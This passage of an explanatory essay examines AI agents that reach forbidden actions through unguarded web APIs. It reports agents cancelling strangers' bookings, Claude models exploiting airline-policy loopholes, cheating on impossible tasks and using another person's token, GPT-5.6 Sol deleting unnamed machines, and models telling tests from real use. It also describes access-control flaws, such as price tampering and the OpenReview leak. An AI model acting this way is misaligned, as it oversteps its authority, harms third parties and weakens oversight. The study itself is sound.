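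An agent can infer from the word "cancel" in an operation's name that the operation frees a place, and from the waiting list who gets a freed place. Combining these inferences takes no special security knowledge. The agent then needs the number of one booking in Thursday's class, which an earlier reply may have contained, and a single request. A limit on how many requests a caller may send would stop the scanner early but would not stop the agent.

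The scanner is still better for some purposes because it tries every variation on its list, even those that make no sense. An agent tries what seems plausible and may never test the odd case that fails.

### From *Beyond Browsing* to learned APIs

Song and colleagues made the first well-known comparison between screens and direct requests. They ran three GPT-4o agents on WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum, a map service and GitLab. The agent that could only browse completed 14.8% of the tasks, the one that could only write code and call APIs completed 29.2%, and a hybrid that could do both completed 38.9%. One task was to count a certain user's changes to a project. The browsing agent scrolled through the history until its 15 steps ran out and answered zero, while three lines of code were enough to get the right number.

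The gain depended on what the APIs covered. On GitLab, the API agent completed 43.9% of tasks, compared with 12.8% for browsing. On the forum, whose API had only 18 endpoints and no way to vote on a post, the API agent completed 9.4%. That doubled to 18.9% after Song and colleagues wrote 13 more endpoints. In a sample of 100 tasks, half were impossible through the API alone. The agent solved 33 of the other 50, which needed an average of only 2.1 API calls each. Its runs were longer, averaging 7.8 steps across all tasks, because it also had to look up documentation, fix mistakes and check results.

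A year later, *WALT* (Prabhu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) did without the documentation. One agent demonstrates a function of a website, such as searching with filters. Another turns the recording into a reusable tool and, where it can, replaces a series of clicks with a single web address that contains the search terms. A test run then checks the tool. The system completed 50.1% of WebArena's tasks, and its methods cut the average number of steps by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4. It ran on the newer GPT-5, so the rise from Song and colleagues' 38.9% can't be credited to the method alone. The tools reproduce what the site's interface offers, so they are mostly shortcuts within U.

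Unbrowse, the system described in *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (Tham, Garcia and Hahn, 2026), records the traffic behind a website, works out the internal API and publishes a description of it, without login details, for other agents to use. On look-up tasks across 94 websites, a stored request took 950 milliseconds on average, compared with 3,404 for a scripted browser. Learning a new site took a median of 8.2 seconds and worked on 18 of 20 sites. Tham works for the company behind Unbrowse. The test also didn't include any tasks that changed data. The comparison may still understate the time saved, because the script already specified where on the page to find each answer, which an agent would have had to work out.

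By 2026 the difference in success had mostly gone. Bechard and colleagues' averages over all 729 tasks put the browser and the shell about level for three of four models:

| Model | Route | Success | Tool calls | Seconds | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Browser | 72.2% | 20.2 | 123 | $3.29 |
| | Shell | 72.7% | 10.8 | 53 | $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Browser | 79.9% | 18.0 | 114 | $3.97 |
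| | Shell | 78.7% | 13.0 | 77 | $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Browser | 73.4% | 10.5 | 117 | $0.43 |
| | Shell | 73.5% | 12.1 | 96 | $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Browser | 68.9% | 13.1 | 106 | $0.69 |
| | Shell | 77.5% | 7.5 | 54 | $0.09 |

The agent with a fixed list of tools did far worse, at 33% to 39%, largely because it had no tool for an operation needed in 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks. Such gaps probably explain why some comparisons favour the screen. *MCPWorld* (2025) measured 70.65% for screen-only agents and 53.23% for agents limited to ready-made tools. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues gave both kinds of agent the same 440 desktop tasks. The best screen agent completed 59.1% and the best command-line agent 48.2%, but the command-line figure rose to 69.3% after they extended the agent's set of skills, using the task-checking programs as a guide. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*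 (2026) found that shell agents did much better on 45 phone tasks and took about half as many steps, but the tasks were chosen to suit the shell.

The newest comparison, *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026), tested the same model with the same operations offered either as buttons on a screen or as an API. The scores differed by at most four points, and the model scored higher with the screen on two of the four sets of tasks. Those tasks involved navigating simulated buildings and picking out objects in scans and videos, which is quite different from using booking software. Still, an agent built today has little reason to avoid the screen if success is the only consideration.

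### Why direct requests suit harmless work

An agent also has reason to call the API directly because it costs less. An agent in a browser has to keep taking in a new picture or outline of the page, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that the meaning of a click depends on things like the window's layout, timing and which field is active. An API call has named fields and returns structured data. On ServiceNow tasks that meant filling in a form, Bechard and colleagues' browser agent used 513,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers charge for) per task and succeeded 67% of the time, while the shell agent used 42,000 and succeeded 89% of the time. To filter a list, an agent working through the screen made 30 to 50 browser calls and often ran out of turns, but a few API calls were enough to do the same task. A short script can also update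 dozens of records in one tool call.

The screen is still the shorter way to get a figure that the application calculates only for display, and the only practical way to use a function that the API lacks, such as ServiceNow's drag-and-drop workflow editor. Neither the screen nor the API is reliable enough for an agent to use unsupervised. With Opus 4.6, the shell agent completed all ten variants for only 40.6% of ServiceNow's task types, and the browser agent did so for 48.4%.

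Bechard and colleagues conclude that agents should use the API by default and open a browser only for the exceptions. That is good advice for someone who wants a list filtered or a laptop ordered, but an agent that follows it may already be working outside the interface before it meets any obstacle in the interface. The shell agent tried to change something in 9 of 465 runs on tasks that only required it to find information. One of these tasks was to read the access token for a GitLab news feed, and three of the four models tried to replace the token.

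## Why an agent takes such a path when nobody told it to

An agent that learns it could cancel a stranger's booking can leave the booking alone, tell the user about the missing check, ask whether to go ahead, or send the request. Finding an edge path takes tools, some knowledge of APIs and a little inference, but a model can be good at finding such paths without being inclined to take them.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, isolated and measured agents' inclination to exceed their authorisation. They turned 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions into 286 tasks in mock applications. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as finishing, and which actions the user has not authorised. In one task, the user wants help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum, but not post there from the user's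 account. The test environment doesn't block the unauthorised actions, and every task can be finished without them.

Zhang and colleagues ran four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and inside three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agent overstepped in 19.2% of them, meaning it did something on the unauthorised list. Three of the models finished about 95% of their tasks, but the completion rate did not correlate with the rate of overstepping across the 24 combinations of model, effort and program.

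### An airline's rule and two ways around it

ASD called the gym incident an example of specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut or loophole that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user intended. The incident is an imperfect example because Bird moved up only one place. A clearer one comes from Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the developer's own account of how it tested the model and what it found. In one test, τ2-bench, the model plays a customer service worker who must follow a company's written policies.

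The airline in this benchmark forbids changes to basic economy bookings, and the expected response in the benchmark is to refuse when a passenger asks for one. Opus 4.5 found two ways to help instead. In some runs it cancelled the booking and made a new one for the dates the passenger wanted, reasoning that this was not a "modification". In others it moved the passenger to a higher cabin and then changed the flight, both of which the policy allowed. It could then move the passenger back down. A back end that checked each request against the policy separately would have accepted every one, because the violation is visible only in the whole sequence.

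The benchmark marked these runs as failures. After Anthropic corrected the airline tasks, the model's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%. The corrections also fixed other errors in the tasks and the grading, so the difference does not measure how often the model used a loophole.

Anthropic's two documents on the model differ on whether this was a fault. The launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, presents the scenario as a case of the model outgrowing the benchmark. dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) quotes the post as calling the upgrade an "insightful (and legitimate)" solution. The system card describes a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. The launch post has a fair case for the upgrade itself, since the passenger pays the fare difference and gets a ticket that allows changes. Downgrading afterwards is harder to defend,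 because its only purpose is to get around the rule.

### Training that rewards finished tasks

An agent may overstep because training has favoured it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely.

Suppose the permitted route is blocked, and the grader gives 1 point for a finished task and 0 otherwise. Stopping to tell the user earns 0, while a workaround that succeeds with probability q earns q on average, so training favours the workaround however small q is. If the grader also detects an overstep with probability d and deducts c points for it, the average becomes q − dc, and training discourages the workaround only if dc is greater than q. For a workaround that succeeds 60% of the time and a grader that detects one overstep in ten, the penalty has to exceed 6 points. A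 grader that checks only whether the right booking exists at the end has a d close to zero.

Developers' own diagnoses fit this account. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the user's intent more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, partly because it was overeager to complete the task. OpenAI suspects that the newer model's greater persistence at the highest reasoning effort contributed, and has seen stronger effects when instructions emphasise persistence. In Irregular's March 2026 experiment, *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, agents given routine office tasks broke through security controls in a simulated company network, but their prompts included insistent lines such as "this task is urgent and must be completed".

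Tests with impossible tasks show the same tendency to try to finish. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model reportedly behind both the gym and the Railway incidents, describes coding problems that have no honest solution. A run ends when the model either gives up or cheats. Opus 4.6 cheated in 50% of runs, and in 23% when the instructions asked it to report unreasonable tasks.

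Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation less well. Their agents always had an acceptable way to finish, so they didn't need to overstep to earn a reward for finishing, though the unauthorised way was sometimes quicker. They also overstepped at almost the same rate with low reasoning effort (19.3%) as with high (19.1%). These results don't refute OpenAI's suspicion about persistence, because the runs were limited to five minutes and 35 turns, and OpenAI is most concerned about long runs.

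A direct test would be to train two copies of a model with different rewards and keep everything else the same. The closest comparison is between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI changed how it graded the newer model during reinforcement learning, and Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope. But OpenAI also changed the data for the earlier stage of training, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the grading contributed to the improvement.

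Developers can't simply train persistence away, because customers pay for it. Axios points out that the same trait led to one of the summer's best results in mathematics, when Claude tried 650 ideas that failed before making a major advance on a 167-year-old problem.

### Rules that a screen leaves unsaid

People learn what they are allowed to do in an application partly from what the screen leaves out. The climbing centre's member sees "Cancel" beside her own two bookings but not beside the other 338, so nobody has to tell her that she may not cancel those. An agent working from the API may not get this cue, and the user's instruction probably doesn't mention the rule either.

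The model will consider only two bookings if it limits itself to what the user has clearly authorised, but all 340 if it does anything that no one has forbidden. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended towards the second approach. The company attributes this to overeagerness and to the model's assumption that actions are allowed unless "explicitly and unambiguously prohibited".

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested how agents behave when they aren't told what they may touch. Their scenarios are ordinary programming tasks with something nearby that the agent should leave alone. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that holds some rubbish and the only copy of a set of live passwords. They wrote two versions of each of 76 scenarios, identical except that one included a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to touch. They ran both versions in Claude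 Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with three models.

| Model inside Claude Code | Overstepping with the limits stated | Overstepping without them |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The effect has the same direction for all three models, but its size is uncertain. When Qu and colleagues also varied the wording, files and distractions at random, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. In the small test with MiniMax-M2.7, the rate without the stated limits was 21.1% in the first run and 6.6% in a repeat. The scenarios involve files on a programmer's machine, so they are only indirect evidence about a booking service.

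In the airline benchmark, Opus 4.5 stopped using the loopholes when Anthropic reworded the policy to say that it was meant to prevent booking changes by any route. The model could already follow this rule, but the original policy had not stated it.

Agents also break rules they have been given, so missing rules can't be the whole explanation. In another set of tests, Anthropic altered computers so that the intended solution to a task no longer worked, and planted an obviously unwanted shortcut, such as a hidden API endpoint. Opus 4.6 took the planted shortcuts slightly less often than Opus 4.5 but improvised more workarounds, even when its instructions discouraged this. When a web page was broken, it frequently ran code in the page or called accidentally exposed APIs, although it had been told to use only the screen. This case is the closest any of these tests comes to an edge path in a web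 application.

Anthropic's staff saw similar behavior in their own work with Opus 4.6. When the model was asked to submit a code change to GitHub but wasn't logged in, it searched an internal system, found an access token that it had identified as someone else's, and used it. In another case, it set a configuration variable whose name included "do not use for something else or you will be fired".

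Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that it recognised these actions as transgressive as it took them. In such cases, the model already had the information that a rule stood in the way, but its drive to finish the task was stronger.

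### When a question sounds like permission

Bird asked whether it was possible to move him to the top of the list. In everyday speech, "can you" and "is there any way to" can begin either a question or a polite request. "Is there any way to get me into Thursday's class?" might mean "tell me my options" or "get me in if you can". An assistant that always answered "yes, I can" and then did nothing would be useless. A model can also take "any way" as permission to ignore the usual limits, though most people probably don't mean that.

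Zhang and colleagues include this problem in a list of 14 pressures that can lead an agent to overstep. One is an instruction with two plausible readings, only one of which the user intends. Another is an instruction that specifies a result but not how far the agent may go to achieve it. Others don't involve wording, such as a permitted route that takes more steps than an unauthorised one.

In 87 pairs of otherwise matching tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures of this kind (23.5%) than when a third party had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). One likely reason is that developers have spent years training models to resist planted instructions. The comparison doesn't separate ambiguous wording from the other ordinary pressures, so it can't show how much harm a phrase like Bird's does.

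Two other pieces of evidence suggest that wording has a limited effect. Bechard and colleagues' shell agent rarely tried to change anything when its task was only to find information. And precise wording doesn't always stop an agent from overstepping. In a case OpenAI describes, a user authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines (computers simulated in software). GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, chose three other machines without asking, and deleted working files there. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost.

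In both situations the agent could have asked. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the rest, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the agent program and the type of application. Asking may not be the cause, because a model that asks more may also be more careful in other ways. The simulated user was also always available and never gave in, which can't be expected of a busy person.

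### Testing a permission by using it

In *AI Genie in the Wild*, Schneier (2026) quotes the gym agent's explanation that it had "tested this with the person in waitlist position #1". "Tested" is fairly accurate, even if it sounds like an excuse for removing a stranger from the waitlist, because a program can find out whether an API has a check by attempting the action.

Most APIs have no way to check whether a request would be allowed without sending it, so the caller has to send the real request and see whether it succeeds. If the back end checks permissions, it rejects a forbidden request and nothing changes, but if the check is missing, it carries out the request and the caller finds out only after the damage is done. The agent could have tested for this flaw only by trying to cancel somebody else's booking. Cancelling Bird's own place would not have revealed it, because the back end should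 accept that request whether or not it checks who owns the booking.

The habit makes sense in programming, where models get much of their practice as agents. A programmer who wants to know whether some code works runs it, usually on a copy that nobody minds losing. An agent with this habit needs to recognise when it is working on a live service, and models sometimes get this wrong. The agent at PocketOS, for example, wrongly guessed that its deletion would affect only staging.

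The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that GPT-6 Astra frequently considered whether its surroundings were simulated, according to the AI publication Transformer. In earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated before acting outside their scope. An agent that makes this mistake sees an irreversible request as a harmless test.

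None of this required the gym agent to run the test. Bird wanted a better place on a list, and the agent could have told him that it had found, but not tried, an operation that might remove other people from it.

### What can be said for the agent

Florian Roth responded to talk of a runaway agent by saying that Bird had asked for something no legitimate feature offered. If so, the correct answer to "is it possible?" was no. Anthropic applies the same principle when it scores its impossible coding tasks, where giving up is the right outcome. Roth's reply also doesn't explain most of the benchmark evidence, because Zhang and colleagues made sure that every task had an acceptable solution.

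The service accepted every request the agent sent, which is a good reason to blame the gym's software provider for the missing check, but it does not mean the agent had permission. This defence is stronger in the airline case, because the written policy, and not just the software, allowed every step. It also matters who loses out. The airline's passenger paid for the upgrade, and the airline had written the rules that permitted it, whereas the person on the gym's waiting list had not agreed to anything and received nothing.

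People cut corners too, and it would be unfair to hold software to a standard that human assistants don't meet. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Qu and colleagues report how people did on the same tasks, so we can't tell from their figures whether agents are worse. But the effort and the consequences differ. Few gym members would take the trouble to remove a rival by hand, and those who did would risk losing their membership. The agent had no such reasons to hesitate, and its user didn't know there was a decision to make.

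### How often it happens, and whether newer models do it less

The 19.2% rate of oversteps that Zhang and colleagues report applies to difficult situations. They built every task around a known temptation, and 118 of the 286 tasks contain malicious instructions from a third party. Nobody knows how often an ordinary task turns into such a situation, so the figure does not support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised. More than a third of the oversteps came from tasks where the unauthorised action did no direct harm, such as reacting to one's own code submission.

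In Qu and colleagues' larger benchmark, with 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, agents overstepped in an average of 10.8% of runs, but the rate varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, an agent program that stops to ask before continuing. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, OpenHands was hardly different from the other programs, possibly because all of them gave the model a way to ask the user. Either way, a model's rate means little unless the program it ran in is also known. Some of Qu and colleagues' figures may also be too high, because when a person rechecked a sample, about a quarter of the runs that the automatic judge had flagged were not oversteps.

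Records of actual use give much lower numbers. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, part of an online digest of Anthropic's system cards, reports that the company's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, which are single outputs from the model. A long task can take a hundred completions. If each carried an independent 0.01% risk, about 1% of such tasks would include an attempt. Anthropic's users also mostly ask for things other than gym classes, and none of these sources gives a rate for consumer errands on live websites, which is the number someone in Bird's position would want.

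Security tests are another case, because in them models are instructed to attack. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. It found three of these incidents by searching about 141,000 records of such tests.

Whether newer models overstep less depends on the models and the test. Comparisons are fairest when one developer ran the same test on both models. Two of the comparisons below come from another page of the same digest, *Claude Opus 4.6*, and the last comes from OpenAI's safety overview for Astra.

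| Older and newer model | Measure | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | Improvised workarounds on impossible screen tasks | More | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | Destructive actions on production systems | 8.2% to 0.8% | *Claude Opus 4.6* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | Cheating on screen tasks | 24% to 13.3% | *Claude Opus 4.6* |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, in simulated coding work | More, though still rare | OpenAI |
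| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | More serious flags in over 54,000 simulated coding tasks | About half as many | OpenAI |

Oversteps are becoming less common, but not steadily. Opus 4.6 got better at avoiding destructive commands in code but worse at respecting the limits of an on-screen interface, so improvement on one kind of overstep does not guarantee improvement on another. Mythos 5 did slightly worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, in Anthropic's overall assessment. With Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents.

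The developers also ran all of these tests on their own models, and some models can tell a test from real use. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 often could, even when it didn't say so, and estimated that this made the model's behaviour look modestly better in tests than it would be in practice. OpenAI tries to reduce the problem by replaying real internal work with simulated tools. When a model had to pick out the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the imitation were perfect. But the replayed work comes from OpenAI's own programmers, and OpenAI warns against reading the results as a direct measure of how the model behaves for customers.

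## Why back ends accept requests their interfaces never make

An agent can cancel a stranger's booking only if the back end carries out the request. Advice that would prevent this dates from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight principles for designing protection. One of them is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." This requires a reliable way to identify the source of every request. Saltzer and Schroeder were also sceptical of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the caller's rights may have changed. A booking site that checks a member's rights when it draws the "Cancel" button, but not when the request arrives, is relying on a remembered result of this kind.

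### Shops that believed the browser

Early online shops broke the principle. In February 2000 the security company ISS published *Form Tampering Vulnerabilities in Several Web-Based Shopping Cart Applications*, an alert about eleven shopping cart programs that kept an item's price in a hidden field of the web page. The browser sent the price back with the order, and the shop used whatever price arrived. A shopper could save the page, change the price, reopen it and submit the order.

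Several of the programs tried to confirm that an order came from the shop's own site by reading a header field that names the previous page. But they accepted orders that lacked the field, and a shopper could also forge it. By the time of the alert, eight of the eleven makers had changed their software, and the other three had not said what they would do.

In *How to Shop for Free Online* (2011), Wang, Chen and colleagues found a subtler kind of misplaced trust. They studied shops that send customers to an outside payment service such as PayPal, so that each purchase involves the shop, the payment service and the shopper's browser. They specified that a shop should mark an item as paid only if the item is the shop's own, the money goes from this shopper to this shop, the payment covers this one item, and the amount equals the price.

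NopCommerce, a popular open-source shop program, failed on the amount. The researchers set up a test shop and bought something priced at $17.76:

1. The shopper clicks the checkout button. The shop stores the order with its price and the status "pending".
2. The shop sends the browser on to PayPal, with the order number and the amount in the web address.
3. The shopper changes the amount to $1.76 and pays that.
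4. PayPal sends the browser back to the shop with a transaction number.
5. The shop's server asks PayPal's server about the transaction and receives the order number and the true amount.
6. The shop looks up the order, sees that it is pending, and marks it as paid.

The shop had the amount actually paid at step 5 but never compared it with the price. Its invoice showed a payment of $17.76. Every message was properly formed and PayPal's response was accurate, so nothing looked wrong from the shop's side or PayPal's.

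Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker who could only call the APIs of the shop and the payment service, in any order and with any values. An agent with an HTTP tool can do the same. With a lawyer's advice, the researchers tried flaws of this kind on real shops, including the large retailer Buy.com, and received the goods. The affected companies then fixed the flaws.

### The OpenReview leak

The OpenReview leak of November 2025 came from one endpoint that lacked a check. Many machine-learning conferences use OpenReview for peer review. Authors are not supposed to know who reviews their papers or which area chair (the senior academic who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision) handles them.

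OpenReview's API has an endpoint for searching user profiles, with a `group` parameter that restricts the search to members of a group. OpenReview also uses groups to record who wrote, reviewed and chaired each submission. Atoms' *The OpenReview / ICLR 2026 Identity Leak* (2025) quotes OpenReview's statement that callers could use the parameter in an unintended way to obtain identities without proper authorization checks.

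A forum user, root, gives the most detailed description in *ICLR = I Can Locate Reviewer*. A caller who put a submission's number and a role into the address got back the profile of the person in that role, with email addresses, employment history and sometimes the name of their doctoral adviser. By this account, the caller didn't have to log in. People shared the address as a template with blanks to fill in, so only the first person had to discover it.

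ICLR, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, suffered most. In a later retrospective, ICLR dates the flaw to the start of the period when authors respond to reviews, three weeks before someone scraped the data. ICLR had earlier mentioned reports that people were exploiting the flaw by 11 November. According to root, a researcher emailed OpenReview a reproducible demonstration on 12 November and got no answer, but the evidence for this is a set of screenshots.

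At 10:09 a.m. US Eastern time on 27 November, ICLR's organisers learned of the bug and alerted OpenReview, which fixed it by 11:10. An hour later the organisers learned that a dataset of 10,000 submissions was already circulating. Early the next morning they found that someone had named the reviewers in comments on 600 papers.

ICLR said the harassment and bribes came from outsiders, but it also had signs of collusion between authors and reviewers. All of this could have begun weeks earlier, so the organisers couldn't tell which scores to trust. They considered starting again with new reviewers but judged the workload unreasonable. (ICLR's final decisions rested on 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people.) Instead, they froze the discussion, restored all reviews and scores to what they were before it began, and gave every paper a new area chair, who had to work out what the result would have been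 if the discussion had continued normally.

ICLR reports that the relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptances was similar to that of earlier years, and takes this as a sign that the approach worked. This is reassuring about the conference as a whole, but it doesn't show whether any particular paper got the decision it would have had without the leak.

The flaw affected every conference on the platform, but the damage elsewhere could be small. ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) reports nine papers where someone had obtained the identity of an area chair or senior area chair. The organisers, who run reviewing for conferences on language processing, replaced those chairs as a precaution. Nearly all the reviews were already final, so few could still be influenced.

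OpenReview added the check in about an hour, and ICLR reset the scores and reassigned the chairs in less than two days, but neither could make the names secret again. By 1 December ICLR had got all the public copies it knew of taken offline, though that didn't remove any private copies.

In all of these accounts, people rather than AI agents edited an address by hand, out of curiosity, in anger or for gain, and the back end answered requests that were in A but outside both U and P.

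### Why the missing check goes unnoticed

Users report access-control mistakes much sooner when the system wrongly refuses a request than when it wrongly accepts one. If the climbing centres' back end refuses a member's cancellation of her own booking, she will probably complain the same day. But nobody complains that it would also let her cancel someone else's booking, because no button sends that request. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that systems should refuse by default because a mistake in a rule that grants access tends to cause a refusal, which people soon notice, while a mistake in a rule that forbids access tends to let somebody in.

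Tests that follow the intended flow miss the fault for the same reason. To catch it, a tester needs a second member's account and a reason to try one member's request on the other's booking. The conference software HotCRP had such a fault in January 2026. Its *Security notice 202601* (2026) explains that any author could use an API flaw to download documents other authors had submitted to CCS 2026, a computer security conference. An attacker took the files of about 500 papers before HotCRP stopped the downloads. An author who used the site as intended would not have come across the flaw.

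Another cause is that different people build the two halves of an application. The interface's developers may assume that the back end checks everything, while the back end's developers may assume that only the interface will call it. Online shops already had a version of this problem in 2000. eWeek's *E-Commerce Insecurity* explains that many sites didn't know they were vulnerable, as some had hired outside contractors and were unfamiliar with the software.

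Today a ready-made module may take the contractor's place. In late March 2025 a security researcher told the Eclipse Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, that an endpoint on its accounts site was exposing user information. Guindon (2025), in *Security Incident Review*, traces the exposure to a module of Drupal, a widely used system for building websites. The foundation had enabled the module on its live site without the recommended restrictions on which fields callers could read. It found that it did not need the endpoint and disabled it. The only requests to the endpoint in its logs for the previous few months came from the researcher and from staff checking the report. The fault can arise this way when one group writes the code and another runs it, but there is little evidence on how often that happens.

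Old endpoints add places where a check can be missing. A company can rarely switch off an old API as soon as it has a new one, because other people's programs still depend on it. OpenReview's documentation, *Using the API*, describes two APIs, the older of which still serves some conferences, mostly from before 2024. During the leak, the platform had to deploy its fix twice, eight minutes apart, to two API addresses. If a team under pressure forgets the older address, the flaw stays open there. The documentation now states that the API enforces the same permissions as the website, which is the right rule and presumably what OpenReview intended before the leak.

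Even a current back end can contain several code paths to the same action, and Meta's password resets and Railway's deletions each went wrong on only one of them. Wang and colleagues traced a similar flaw in Interspire, a commercial shop program, to a function that several parts of the program used to look up orders. Notices from the payment service normally included the order number, but requests from the shopper's browser often did not, so the developers let the function use a number stored in the browser when none was supplied. As a result, if a payment notice arrived with the order number blank, the function took the number from the shopper's browser. An attacker could get one genuine notice with a blank number, send it repeatedly, and check out any number of equally priced orders while paying for only one.

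Code written by language models may make these omissions more common. Models have seen many login checks, which look much the same everywhere, but a person who asks for "a page that shows an invoice" may not think to say who is allowed to see it. The page will still work when that person tries it with their own invoices.

Research on how models read code gives this some indirect support. When Duarte and colleagues let an agent search applications without a fixed procedure, it found 3 of 30 known access-control flaws. Their own system, using the same model, found 19 by working out what each route should guarantee before judging the code. The model could evidently infer many of the missing rules, but mostly didn't without the procedure. A model that writes code without such a procedure could easily leave out the same rules. However, this result is about finding flaws, and doesn't establish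 that generated applications have more of them than applications people write.

### How common broken access control is

Broken access control again ranks first in OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), which draws on data from more than 2.8 million applications. On average, 3.73% of the applications tested had one or more of the 40 types of weakness in this category. Cryptographic failures were slightly more common, at 3.80%, but rank fourth because OWASP also considers how easily attackers can exploit a weakness and how much harm it does.

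Resilient Cyber's *The OWASP Top 10 Gets Modernized* quotes OWASP as saying that 100% of the applications tested had some form of broken access control. This is very different from OWASP's other figure, and the two can't both be the share of applications with at least one such weakness.

The two figures may be compatible if 3.73% is an average over the 40 types, which would fit the way OWASP collected its data, one type at a time. If each type occurred in 3.73% of applications, independently of the others, the share of applications with at least one would be 1 − 0.9627⁴⁰, or about 78%, which is much closer to 100% but still short of it. The 100% may instead have originally referred to applications tested for the category, whatever the outcome. Either way, 3.73% is not the chance that a particular booking site has a gap.

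The figure probably misses many ownership failures too. OWASP says its data are largely limited to what the industry can test for automatically. Semgrep, which supplied some of the data, makes a code scanner that found none of Duarte and colleagues' 30 flaws. Scanners are better at finding injection flaws, in which a user's text ends up as part of a database command, because that is dangerous in any application. On the other hand, the category now includes server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets the server to send requests, and which has little to do with edge paths. The ranking is good evidence that access control failures are common and do serious damage, but it can't provide a rate for the failures that matter here.

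*Issue 285*, an API security newsletter, reports that the researcher Alex Schapiro found flaws in Avelo Airlines' reservation system that exposed millions of passenger records.

### When hardly anyone bothers to look

Many small services have probably had missing checks for years without harm. Criminals have little to gain from a pilates timetable, and few members have the skill to probe it. Saltzer and Schroeder accepted that in some applications a lack of knowledge about computers might be enough protection.

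They also described how to judge when such protection is no longer enough, by comparing the effort needed to get around it, the "work factor", with the resources of a likely attacker. In their example, a four-letter password has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities, which may be adequate if the attacker has to type each one at a terminal. A computer that tries a million passwords a second can try them all in less than half a second. They added that the method is hard to apply when the attacker has to search for a programming error, since nobody can say in advance how long the search will take. A missing ownership check is this kind of error, and agents shorten the search.

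The TianPan.co blog post *Security by Obscurity and the Agent Reading Your Wiki* calls the effort of finding a hidden endpoint a "time tax". Its example is an internal endpoint for issuing refunds, safe for ten years because nobody outside the original team would guess its address. Then a colleague connects an agent to the company's wiki, and a junior engineer asks it how refunds work. The agent combines details from an old diagram, an exported chat and a half-written incident report, and answers with the address, the type of token and a sample request. The post presents an argument without data, but agents already follow these steps when they look for an API.

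An invented example gives an idea of the scale. Suppose a booking service has 100,000 users, and in any year 1 user in 1,000,000 probes its API by hand. The expected number of attempts is

100,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.1 a year,

or about one every ten years. Now suppose that agents run 10,000 errands a year on the service, and that 1 errand in 1,000 leads the agent to try a request that the user isn't allowed to make. The expected number is

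10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10 a year.

Agents run a tenth as many errands as there are users, but each errand is a thousand times as likely to produce an attempt, so agents make a hundred times as many attempts in total. The real rate for such errands is unknown, and 1 in 1,000 may be far too high, but agents would still make as many attempts as human users at a rate of 1 in 100,000.

The same numbers explain why a sensible manager might have left the check out. Say that each successful attempt costs the service $500 in refunds and staff time, and that writing the check costs $1,000. With human probing alone, the expected loss is $50 a year, and the check would take twenty years to pay for itself. With agents the expected loss is $5,000 a year, and the check pays for itself in about ten weeks. (This counts only the service's own costs and not those of the person who loses a place in the class.)

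Real attempts would be less evenly spread than these averages imply. Thousands of agents may run on the same model, so if that model tends to try a certain request, many of them will try it. A service could receive no such requests for a year and then a burst of them after a new model comes out. The argument is also weaker for banks and large shops, because criminals have always had good reason to study them. People can also make probing easier for each other without AI, as they did by sharing the OpenReview address.

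### People who send agents to look

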